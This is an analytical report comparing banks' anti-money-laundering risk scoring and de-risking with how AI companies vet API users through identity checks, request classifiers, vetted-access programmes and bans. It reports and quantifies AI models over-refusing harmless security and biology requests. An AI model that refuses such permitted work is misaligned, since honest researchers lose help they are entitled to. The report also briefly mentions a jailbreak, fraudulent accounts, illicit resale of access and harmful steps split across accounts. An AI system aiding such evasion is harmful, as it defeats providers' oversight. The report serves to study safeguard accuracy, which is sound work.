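The Algemene Rekenkamer studied three groups of bank customers. Of 75 PEPs, all former politicians or judges, about 90% said their bank had checked them. Of 149 owners of restaurants and similar businesses, 70% had experienced no checks, although their sector handles a lot of cash and counts as high risk. Owners whose bank did question them usually had to give only a short explanation. A real Dutch restaurant owner would therefore probably have an easier time than the one in the example.

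Mosques and migrant churches described more frequent and more intrusive checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. Banks questioned mosques even about domestic transfers that involved no cash. This part of the audit relies on interviews with umbrella organisations, because too few individual institutions answered the questionnaire. The interviews show that the groups have different experiences, but not how large the difference is.

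The auditors also examined 217 reports of suspected laundering that banks had filed, and found that 61.8% concerned someone with a foreign-sounding surname, which is out of proportion to the number of people with a migration background in the country. They call this a possible sign of discrimination but not proof, because migrants may, for instance, more often be victims of labour exploitation, and transfers to countries on risk lists attract more scrutiny.

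A better test would be to compare how often the authorities found the reports suspicious. If they did so less often for people with foreign-sounding names than for others, banks would seem to be reporting these people on weaker grounds. But the Dutch agency that receives the reports doesn't know which ones it has dealt with, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Executive summary* (2026).

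KPMG's survey found that almost one in ten people in the Netherlands felt that banks or payment firms had discriminated against them. This figure includes people who weren't sure and covers all services, including mortgages. Respondents most often cited age as the ground and excessive checks as the behaviour. The survey measured how people felt, not whether their treatment was unlawful.

British evidence on PEPs is more reassuring but limited. For its report *The treatment of Politically Exposed Persons* (2024), the FCA contacted over 1,000 PEPs and received 65 replies, mostly complaints about excessive questions or about refusals and closures with little explanation. It then reviewed 15 firms and 40 customer files. Seven of the firms defined PEPs or their relatives and associates too broadly, and one routinely included cousins. The FCA found no customer rejected solely for being a PEP. In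 the Dutch audit, however, PEPs said that banks often cited their status as the reason for the steps they took, especially serious ones such as refusing an account.

### What the law allows

British banks can generally refuse customers for commercial or risk reasons, because UK law provides no universal right to a bank account. They may not discriminate by race, sex, religion or other protected characteristics. The nine largest banks must offer eligible individuals a basic account, but they can refuse even that on financial crime grounds. Businesses and charities have no equivalent right.

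Under European law, a bank that runs extra checks on customers because of their foreign surnames discriminates directly. The Dutch human rights institute found in July 2024 that ING had done this, in a case where ING blocked a €100 transfer. ING apologised the following May, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025). The institute's rulings aren't legally binding, but offenders take some action in response to about 80% of its findings of discrimination.

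Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Preventing money laundering is a legitimate aim, so the dispute is about whether the rule is necessary. In NL Times' *Ethnically diverse clients face more checks at Dutch banks*, the banks' side argues that the European Commission and FATF choose the countries on the risk lists. The Dutch anti-racism coordinator replies that an unintended effect can still be discrimination.

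The Netherlands Court of Audit (2026) takes a position between the two. It accepts that treating groups differently may be justifiable if the approach has been shown to work and follows actual risk. But it concludes that nobody can say the differences are justified, because nobody knows how effective the Dutch checks are. This puts the burden of proof on those who run the checks, which seems right when they already know that the checks harm honest people.

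The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It also lets people request the data a company holds on them, although countries can limit this right to protect investigations. The regulation's strict limits on using data about ethnicity and religion make it harder to test whether a score burdens one group. A bank that doesn't record its customers' ethnicity may have to guess it from surnames, as the auditors did.

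### Why banks drop whole groups

Banks defend themselves partly by pointing to the law. For example, 60% of the Dutch PEPs said their bank had also checked their relatives. Many found this excessive, but the law requires it.

Banks also say careful review costs too much. Suppose a small charity earns a bank $200 a year and enhanced checks on it cost $600. The bank loses $400 a year even if it's certain the charity is honest. A more accurate score would help only if it moved the charity out of the high tier. Dutch banks put their total compliance costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024, and the eight banks in the audit had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff working to prevent money laundering.

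There is good evidence that fear of penalties makes banks strict with customers regardless of risk. After ING and ABN AMRO paid settlements of hundreds of millions of euros, the Dutch central bank put non-compliant banks through long repair programmes. The auditors found that these programmes led to strict checks that weren't based on risk. In the UK, a few firms took on no PEPs while in similar programmes.

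Regulators reply that no rule requires a bank to drop a whole category of customers. The Treasury calls de-risking "not consistent with the risk-based approach" in its strategy, which the MSB Association excerpts in *AMLA Department of the Treasury's De-Risking Strategy* (2023). The FCA likewise expects firms to act in proportion to the risks they identify, not to apply a generic approach.

The regulators are right about the rules, but a bank still loses little by turning away an honest charity and may pay a large fine for keeping a launderer. GAO concluded in 2018 that American regulators had not fully assessed how their oversight leads banks to drop customers. Telling banks to be proportionate will probably achieve little unless supervisors also accept that a bank with sensible controls will sometimes miss a launderer.

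FATF addressed part of this problem in February 2025. It now requires measures to be "proportionate", meaning that they match the level of risk and effectively reduce it. Supervisors must also consider what a bank has already done to reduce a risk, so that they don't push the bank into overcompliance. Opening an account remotely now counts as a sign of potentially higher risk only if the bank lacks suitable safeguards. If the restaurant owner's bank lowered her channel score from 4 to 3 for this reason, her total would fall to 3.35, which is medium.

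Simplified checks do little for customers who remain rated high-risk. Singapore offers some high-risk customers, including people convicted of serious financial crimes, a limited account with closer monitoring, according to FATF's June 2025 guidance. Banks there must document their risk assessments and have a clear process for reviewing refusals and closures. Limiting an account reduces the bank's risk but still lets the customer receive wages and pay rent.

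### Notice, reasons and appeals

New British rules require banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, up from two months, and to explain the closure in specific terms. They apply to contracts made from 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). But banks don't have to give the minimum notice if they think a customer is using the account for crime, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*. The rules may therefore do little for a customer whom a bank wrongly suspects of laundering money.

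She can still complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service has a team for account closures that can assess sensitive matters such as suspected financial crime, so someone independent can examine the bank's reasons even if the customer can't. It can also order the bank to reopen the account. France goes further and gives residents a right to an account and a quick appeal against closure, and Belgium extends the right to businesses.

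The US Treasury's 2023 strategy recommended giving customers notice where possible and tracking changes in banks' relationships with the most affected groups, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023). More recent measures have focused on politics and reputation. In October 2026 the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had policies between 2020 and September 2025 that may have led them to refuse or limit services because of customers' beliefs or lawful businesses. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists oil, coal and firearms among the restricted industries. These policies don't show how many customers the banks refused, though the head of the OCC called the report "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination.

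The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau then promised to act against such practices, although Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether the bureau has the authority to do so. The campaign could help some customers whom banks reject over reputation, which 68% of the border banks in GAO's survey gave as a reason for closing accounts. It offers less to money transmitters and charities that banks turn away because of laundering risk.

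## How do AI companies judge the risk of their API users today?

Companies that sell access to AI models have much the same problem as banks. A few customers are dishonest, and their requests can look exactly like everyone else's. An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive the answers, usually without anyone at the AI company seeing them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, check the identity of some users, screen requests automatically, ban accounts that break their rules, and relax some restrictions for users they have vetted. They publish a good deal about these steps but very little about their accuracy.

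Suppose a woman runs a small penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' computer systems with their permission to find security holes. She wants to use a model through the API to write her test code.

### Checks on identity

Neither company asks everyone for proof of identity. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may require verification before a customer can use certain models or features. A customer who fails can keep using whatever she already had access to. A business may have to give its legal name, address, registration number and intended use, which OpenAI can check against official records. The business review may also include "compliance or risk screening", which OpenAI doesn't explain. An individual must show a physical government ID, may also have to take a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation.

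Anthropic uses an outside firm, Persona, to collect similar evidence. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company is introducing the checks for "a few use cases", and that it may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks on the platform. The document says in one place that Anthropic uses the data only to confirm who someone is, and in another that it also uses the data to meet its legal and safety obligations. The second wording might allow a fact from the tester's passport to count towards a risk rating, but the first wouldn't.

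Checking a passport confirms the tester's identity but doesn't reveal what she will do with the model, so a criminal with valid papers passes. The check can also reject an honest user because of a blurred photo. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user blamed a lockout on software misreading the language of a document, and was told that support staff couldn't reset the check or allow another attempt. OpenAI's current guidance says a retry or appeal may be available in some cases. Its staff still can't override a result or explain a particular decision, whereas European banks must be able to override any score their software generates.

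### Screening requests

Most restrictions apply to a request regardless of who sends it. The companies use classifiers, models that sort requests into permitted and suspect. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides suspect cybersecurity requests into two categories. Anthropic blocks all users from work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "dual use" work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but vetted users can have that block lifted. OpenAI may block a suspect request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and the model itself may also refuse.

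Anthropic's two most capable models show most clearly how much these classifiers matter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is available only to organisations and individuals whose applications Anthropic has approved.

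A security tester might ask for code to prove that a client's login page has a security flaw, and a criminal could send the same request word for word. Whether blocking it is a false positive depends on who is asking and whether the client agreed, and the classifier can't determine either from the text. Some other checks don't require guessing the user's intentions. About 84% of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026 came from matching uploads against known abuse images.

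The published accuracy figures for classifiers each measure one narrow aspect of performance. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one known jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) in over 99% of cases. That figure is the classifier's recall for a single technique. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can work out how many of the requests it blocks are harmless.

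A month later the company reported progress on harmless requests. When Fable 5 flags a biology question, the system falls back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. This is a relative change, so the number of harmless questions still diverted depends on the old rate. If the old classifier had diverted 10 of every 1,000 harmless biology questions, an 85% cut would leave 1.5, but if it had diverted 200, 30 would remain. The count of fallbacks also includes any that were justified.

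An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, comes closer to a real false-positive rate. It sent Fable 5 questions from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice academic exam questions, and counted how many the classifier blocked. Its labels are more reliable than any bank's, because exam questions are clearly harmless. But people who use the API for work rarely send exam questions, and Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time without changing the model. The test dates from June 2026, so the August update has probably made its biology results obsolete.

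Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards hinder an honest scientist. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards seldom mattered on this benchmark. They probably matter far more to the tester, whose ordinary work is what the cybersecurity classifiers are designed to detect.

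OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models helped with a set of advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95%. The difference shows how much help an honest security tester loses if the company hasn't vetted her. It isn't a false-positive rate, because OpenAI chose the requests for being risky and didn't sort them by whether the person asking was honest.

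OpenAI says its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic says it chose "a wider safety margin" because the model was better at cyberattacks. It expected its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless requests as a result. That may well be a sensible choice, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing how many harmless requests the wider margin blocks and how many attacks it prevents.

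### Wider access for vetted users

Both companies let security specialists apply for looser restrictions, because they can't tell from the text of a request who is asking. Anthropic at first chose the users itself. In April 2026 it gave an early Mythos model to a small group of organisations that protect important software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Since October it has offered three levels of access by application. The table shows the terms in the current edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

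| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Testing power grids or flight systems | 25 | None |

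The tester needs Red Team access. A well-known firm can qualify with one proof, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. If the woman founded her firm eight months ago, she fails the registration requirement even if she is honest. She could still get Defense access, but that doesn't cover penetration testing. Meeting every condition doesn't guarantee approval.

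Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized access together with the US government. Users at every level must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some customers who already have an exemption can keep their exemption.

OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two levels: Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red, for advanced security testing. Individual applicants have to pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In August OpenAI offered both levels to individuals, but it now limits Red to organisations, with a few exceptions. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, so honest, qualified researchers there can't use it.

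The approval a user needs depends on the model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol but keeps the standard safeguards for them on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red approval to get fewer refusals.

### Is there a combined score?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a combined risk score for its users, or weights for the factors it considers. What they do publish is lists of factors. In an October edition of its programme's rules, Anthropic gave five that can affect eligibility:

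- the nature of the organisation's work
- whether Anthropic can verify who it is
- the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access
- whom the work is ultimately for, with more caution about military, intelligence and police customers
- the level of access it wants

OpenAI's listed criteria for access are identity and trust checks, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion measures the benefit of giving someone access rather than the risk, so a well-connected security firm could get approval ahead of an equally honest but obscure one. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much weight it gives this criterion.

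We can only infer whether either company turns such factors into a number. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Employees can't have judged that many one by one, so software must have made or proposed most of the decisions. It may calculate a score for each account, but it could also apply simple rules, such as banning any account created in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. OpenAI's "risk screening" could mean calculating a score or just searching for names on sanctions lists.

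There is firmer evidence that human review and past behaviour both play a part in these judgements. Anthropic restricts its programme on Amazon's cloud service because that service doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. So employees can evidently review at least some flags, much as a bank's analysts review alerts. Anthropic also lists "repeated violations" among its reasons for bans, which implies that it keeps a record for each account. It doesn't say how many violations lead to a ban, or whether an old one counts as much as a recent one.

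Google's cloud sells access to Anthropic's models as well as Google's own. Customers there who want the looser restrictions on Claude have to share data with Anthropic and apply to it for approval. IT Brew (2025) mentions administrator controls for Google's Gemini app, but these help an employer manage its staff's access rather than help Google judge how risky the employer is.

### Bans and appeals

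Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it reverses. The table combines the latest figures, from *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), with Anthropic's figures for late 2025 and those in two of its older reports, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals |
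|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 0.14% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 0.14% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 0.37% | 10.6% |

These figures cover all of Anthropic's products, so they don't show how many API users it banned. They count accounts, and one person may have opened several. The reasons for bans also vary widely. A student who signs up from an unsupported country and a criminal who keeps trying to write ransomware would each add one to the total.

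It is tempting to read the 0.37% as the share of bans that were mistakes. That would be right only if everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won. In fact about 11 million of the 11.4 million bans drew no appeal, and Anthropic turned down or had not yet granted another 356,000 appeals. Let *n* be the share of unappealed bans that were wrong, and *a* the share of those 356,000 that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a real mistake, the number of wrong bans was

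42,000 + 356,000*a* + 11,002,000*n*

If *a* is 5% and *n* is 1%, there were about 170,000 wrong bans, or 1.5% of all bans. That is four times the figure from reversals alone, and about 110,000 of these wrong bans were never appealed. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed the appealed ones, the total number of wrong bans would be about 1.2 million.

The true value of *n* is probably lower than that, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, and someone who opens accounts in bulk may abandon the ones Anthropic closes. But honest users may also give up, or switch to a competitor in less time than an appeal would take. A company can also reinstate a guilty user to give them a second chance, so a reversal doesn't prove that the company made a mistake. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures how these effects balance out.

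The rise in the success rate of appeals, from about 3% to nearly 11%, is just as ambiguous. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people when it banned eight times as many accounts. Its reviewers may also have become more careful, or a single faulty rule may have led to thousands of bans that Anthropic then reversed together.

Even a perfect count of wrong bans would give only the false discovery rate, the share of banned accounts that were innocent. The false-positive rate also requires the number of innocent accounts that Anthropic didn't ban, and recall requires the number of offenders it missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers some of its consumer services, describes two ways of finding violations, automated detection and user reports. Anyone whom neither method catches is missing from these figures.

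### Complaints from researchers

Ban figures leave out users who were blocked but kept their accounts, and the evidence about them is mostly individual complaints. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content (2026)*, a professional security tester describes running into Anthropic's new restrictions in April 2026 while using its coding tool for research. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic's verification programme that afternoon. The classifier had treated the researcher like any unverified user, and a review of their identity and work changed the result.

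Vetting can also go wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

Such reports can't show how common wrongful restrictions are. Researchers are more likely to write about their experience if it annoyed them, and a criminal could tell the same story. The reports do show that an honest user can lose access because a classifier flagged them, a reviewer decided against them or a technical fault occurred. A classifier's false-positive rate would include only the first of these.

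### Is the account holder the user?

Most of these checks concern the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. An analyst told IT Brew in 2025 that OpenAI's verification focused on organisations, not individual users. If the tester's firm passes, all her employees send requests under its name. A company that builds a chatbot on the API may pass on requests from thousands of people whom neither company has checked.

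Account holders may also sell their access or have it stolen, and a passport check on the original customer doesn't show who bought or stole it. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models.

Both companies restrict sharing most tightly for vetted users. OpenAI forbids them to resell Daybreak access or use it in products for customers. Anthropic will consider services in which a tester's staff operate the model for clients, but it doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers instruct the model themselves. Anthropic also requires Defense users to replace their API keys, the codes that identify an account, at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key.

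These rules make stolen access harder to use, but they don't apply to the many customers who never seek vetting. If one of those customers lets other people use her account, the account's violation record combines everyone's behaviour, and a ban for one person's violations cuts off everyone who uses it.

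## What does the banking record predict for scoring API users?

An AI company could rate its API customers using rough equivalents of the four groups of risk factors that banks use. It would be harder to know whether those equivalents are related to misuse.

### From bank customers to API users

| Factor group | Equivalent for an API user | What it might reveal about misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Country of her account, papers and internet connection | Little, because a dishonest user can hide it |
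| Product | Model and capabilities she uses | How much harm she could do, but hardly whether she means to |
| Delivery channel | Direct, through a cloud provider or through a reseller | Something, mainly if the reseller is unauthorised |
| Customer type | Individual, company or research body | Something, if an institution really supervises her |

A user's country has some connection with misuse. According to Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI labs had run 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. (Didit sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in such reports.) But people who open fraudulent accounts can give a false country. A score based on the stated country would raise the risk scores of honest users in China but not that of a lab that claimed to be somewhere else.

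Those accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual. Links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or the same pattern of requests, are probably more informative than anything about a single account. They are also the nearest equivalent to complex company ownership, the most consistent predictor in Transcrime's data.

A user's choice of model is better evidence of how much damage she could do than of whether she intends any. A user of the most capable cybersecurity model could do more damage than a user of a small one, but most people who want the more capable model presumably have security work to do. As with a checking account at a bank, knowing how a customer uses the product is more useful than knowing that she has it.

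Channel looks more promising. *Free tokens for sale*, research by the security company Okta, describes Poison Claude, a reseller that offers cheap access to Anthropic's models. The reseller says it gets bonus credits by buying accounts, and Okta thinks it probably also signed up fraudulently for free credits on Amazon's cloud. An account that supplies such a reseller breaks Anthropic's rules regardless of what the reseller's customers ask the models to do, though many of those customers may only want a discount. This evidence doesn't count against ordinary cloud customers, who may use a cloud provider just because they already rent servers there.

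Customer type can help in scoring risk if an institution knows the user and has something to lose. A university that vouches for a biologist has seen her laboratory, but an AI company hasn't. However, *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of how models respond to biology requests, warns that people can share credentials and that it is hard to verify intent as well as identity. Having nobody to vouch for them also doesn't make independent researchers dangerous.

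These factors can rank an honest user above a criminal. The security tester whose firm is eight months old might get 4 points for customer type, 3 for geography, 5 for product and, because she buys access through a small reseller, 3 for channel. With the first set of weights from the restaurant example, her score is 1.40 + 0.75 + 1.25 + 0.45 = 3.85, which is high. A criminal who has bought the account of an established American company would get 5 for product and 1 for each of the other factors, which gives him a low score of 2.0.

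### One check or two

Suppose an API has 1,000,000 accounts and people seriously misuse 100 of them, for example to prepare cyberattacks. This base rate of 0.01% is invented. Anthropic's ban figures cover too broad a range of offences to help estimate the real rate.

A check with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the 100 misused accounts and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. Its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false flags and raise precision to 47%, but the check could then wrongly flag only one innocent account in 10,000.

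The company could instead run a second check on the 10,089 flagged accounts. If this check also has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it flags 81 of the 90 misused accounts and about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. Precision rises to 45%, but the company misses nine more misused accounts.

The calculation depends on the word "unrelated". With two checks, the earlier formula for precision becomes

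precision = *br*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> / (*br*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *b*)*f*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>2</sub>)

where *b* is again the base rate, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>1</sub> belong to the first check, and *r*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> belong to the second *among the accounts that the first one flagged*. A check that wrongly flags 1% of all innocent accounts may wrongly flag far more of these, because they have something in common.

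For instance, suppose 10,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security professionals. Both checks react to words like "exploit", so each wrongly flags 80% of the professionals and only 0.2% of everyone else. Each check still flags only about 1% of all innocent accounts. The first flags 8,000 professionals and 1,980 other innocent users. The second flags 6,400 of those professionals again, but only about four of the other users.

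| Checks | Misused accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One, false-positive rate 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One, false-positive rate 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two at 1%, unrelated errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two at 1%, both react to the same words | 81 | 6,404 | 1.2% |

In the last row, the second check clears nearly all the ordinary users but leaves the security professionals flagged. A company that assumed the two checks' errors were unrelated would believe that almost half its remaining flags were correct, when in fact about one in 80 was.

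Some evidence suggests that safeguards share their mistakes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software around it on biology tasks. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology, so a model might refuse a harmless task that contained an alarming word and miss a hazard hidden in a protein file. Two checks that both rely on wording would tend to make the same errors.

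OpenAI says it tries to avoid this by training the model's own refusals separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Separate training should help, but the card doesn't report how often the two still make the same mistake. Results from banking are mildly encouraging. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) used language models as a second check on sanctions alerts and found that they let through about 2% of the listed people, for reasons that differed from model to model. If that holds more widely, two different models would at least miss different offenders.

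The surest way to keep the errors of two checks unrelated is to give the second check different information. If a classifier flags the tester for what she typed, another model that reads the same text adds little. A letter from her client, or her firm's entry in a public register, would give the company information that isn't in the text.

### Profile scores alone will mostly flag innocent users

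This prediction is close to certain as long as serious misuse is rare. If one user in 10,000 is a misuser, a profile would have to be about 10,000 times as common among misusers as among innocent users for half the people it flags to be misusers. The companies that Transcrime's model flagged were only two and a half times as likely as the average company to have an enforcement record.

The prediction would be wrong if a company investigated a random sample of accounts whose profiles scored as high risk, judged them by what they had done, and found that most had seriously misused the model. This might happen for a very narrow profile, such as accounts that share a payment card with a known attacker. A company could also make the prediction look wrong by counting the profile itself as misuse. For example, a score based on country will predict misuse extremely well if "misuse" includes signing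 up from an unsupported country.

### Companies blamed for misses will flag too much

Banks raise and report too many alerts partly because regulators punish misses more than false alarms. AI companies have begun to face similar pressure. Poireault reports that the US had imposed export controls in response to the jailbreak that Anthropic's new classifier targets. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to block that technique, even if doing so also blocked honest work.

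Days after Fable 5 came back with the classifier, the Russian report *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (Antipov, 2026) said it was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. That fits the prediction, but security researchers were already complaining in June, before the model's return. One told TechCrunch that the model would downgrade a user merely for asking it to write secure code, according to *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026). These complaints can't show whether the rate of wrongful blocks rose.

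OpenAI's figures are better evidence because they compare two models on the same test. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, sent both models BioTIER's harmful and harmless biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and 4.7% of the harmless ones. If there were 1,000 harmless biology requests for every harmful one, Astra would refuse about 220 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful one it refused.

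Whether that is too much depends on how bad the harmful requests are. Astra is a more capable model, so more caution may be reasonable even if nobody had blamed OpenAI. OpenAI also found that across sensitive topics, Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. Anthropic's August update made Fable 5 divert fewer biology questions, which a company afraid only of missing harmful requests would not do.

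AI companies have a commercial reason, which banks mostly lack, to avoid false flags, because their users can switch within minutes. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude to look for security holes in his own project. He ran into Claude's safeguards after it had found one, and finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. This is a single account, but it shows how a company can lose business through a false flag.

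The prediction is therefore only moderately likely to hold in general, but more likely to hold right after a public failure. A company could test it by running a fixed set of harmless requests through its safeguards before and after such a failure. If the share of requests blocked stays the same across several failures, the prediction is wrong.

### Models trained on past bans will repeat their gaps

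Selective labels are a problem here too, because a model trained on an AI company's bans would learn little about misuse the company never noticed.

Bans are also a less specific label than SARs. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, and sign-ups from unsupported locations as reasons for a ban. If 900 of 1,000 bans were for location and 100 for dangerous requests, a model that detected only location would find 90% of the banned accounts and score well in a back-test, but it would miss every account banned for dangerous requests.

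Some misuse is hard to label. OpenAI's system card describes users who combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. If no single account does anything that warrants a ban, none is labeled an offender in the training data.

A company's own ratings can widen the gap. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of cybersecurity request for accounts it considers higher risk, and it monitors more of their activity. This may well catch more attackers, but it also produces more refusals and flags for the same behaviour. If those flags feed into the next rating, an honest security researcher could stay in the high-risk group for much the same reason as the restaurant owner.

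The prediction very likely holds for a company that uses bans as its main labels, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed how much it relies on them. A company could test the prediction on misuse it learned about in another way, such as from the police or a victim. The prediction would be wrong if a model trained on bans found these cases about as often as the ones the company detected itself.

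### The burden will fall on some countries and professions

For security and biology researchers, this has already happened. According to OpenAI's system card, without special access Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing code to prove a vulnerability was real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A tester waiting for approval therefore loses nearly all of this help, even if she has done nothing wrong.

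The size of the burden in biology is less clear. *BioSecBench-Refusal* found significant refusal rates for routine tasks. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measured how often safeguards interfered with harmless biology requests and found upper confidence bounds of 51.8% and 40.9%. The true rates may be much lower, but with bounds this high, the test doesn't show that the safeguards reliably separate harmless requests from dangerous ones.

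There is less evidence on how providers treat country risk. In October 2026 holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed nationality as the cause. If nationality was the cause, Anthropic gave the subscriber's passport more weight than their country of residence. OpenAI says it is taking further steps to restrict access to its security programme in high-risk jurisdictions.

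Innocent users from some countries will probably face more checks and refusals than innocent users from others, as happens with bank customers. A company could refute this prediction by publishing false-positive rates that are roughly equal across countries and professions, based on cases that reviewers investigated without seeing the user's nationality. The number of bans per country wouldn't settle the question, because real misuse may also vary between countries.

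### How far does the comparison hold?

AI companies differ from banks in several ways that could make these predictions too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

The most important difference is that an AI company can usually see what the customer asks for. A bank that sees a $9,000 deposit has to guess where the cash came from, while an AI company that receives a request to "encrypt every file in this hospital and demand payment" can see the harmful purpose in the request itself. This greatly weakens the case for expecting AI companies to flag mostly innocent people, because they don't have to rely on profiles. They also have less need to use nationality as a clue. But access to the requests strengthens the prediction about security and biology researchers, because their honest work contains the same words and methods that the classifiers look for.

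Access to the content doesn't guarantee accurate judgements either. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026) used two language models to find malicious periods in the activity of individual computer users. For the four users with the most data, the system found 80–87% of the malicious periods, but its precision was only 29–47%. For the user with the lowest precision, 520 of the 751 periods were harmless, so choosing periods at random would have been right 31% of the time, slightly more often than the system was. The system must have flagged at least 85% of those harmless periods. One of the models was small and old, so a current one would probably do better. But malicious activity would be far rarer on an API than in this user's data, which would tend to lower precision.

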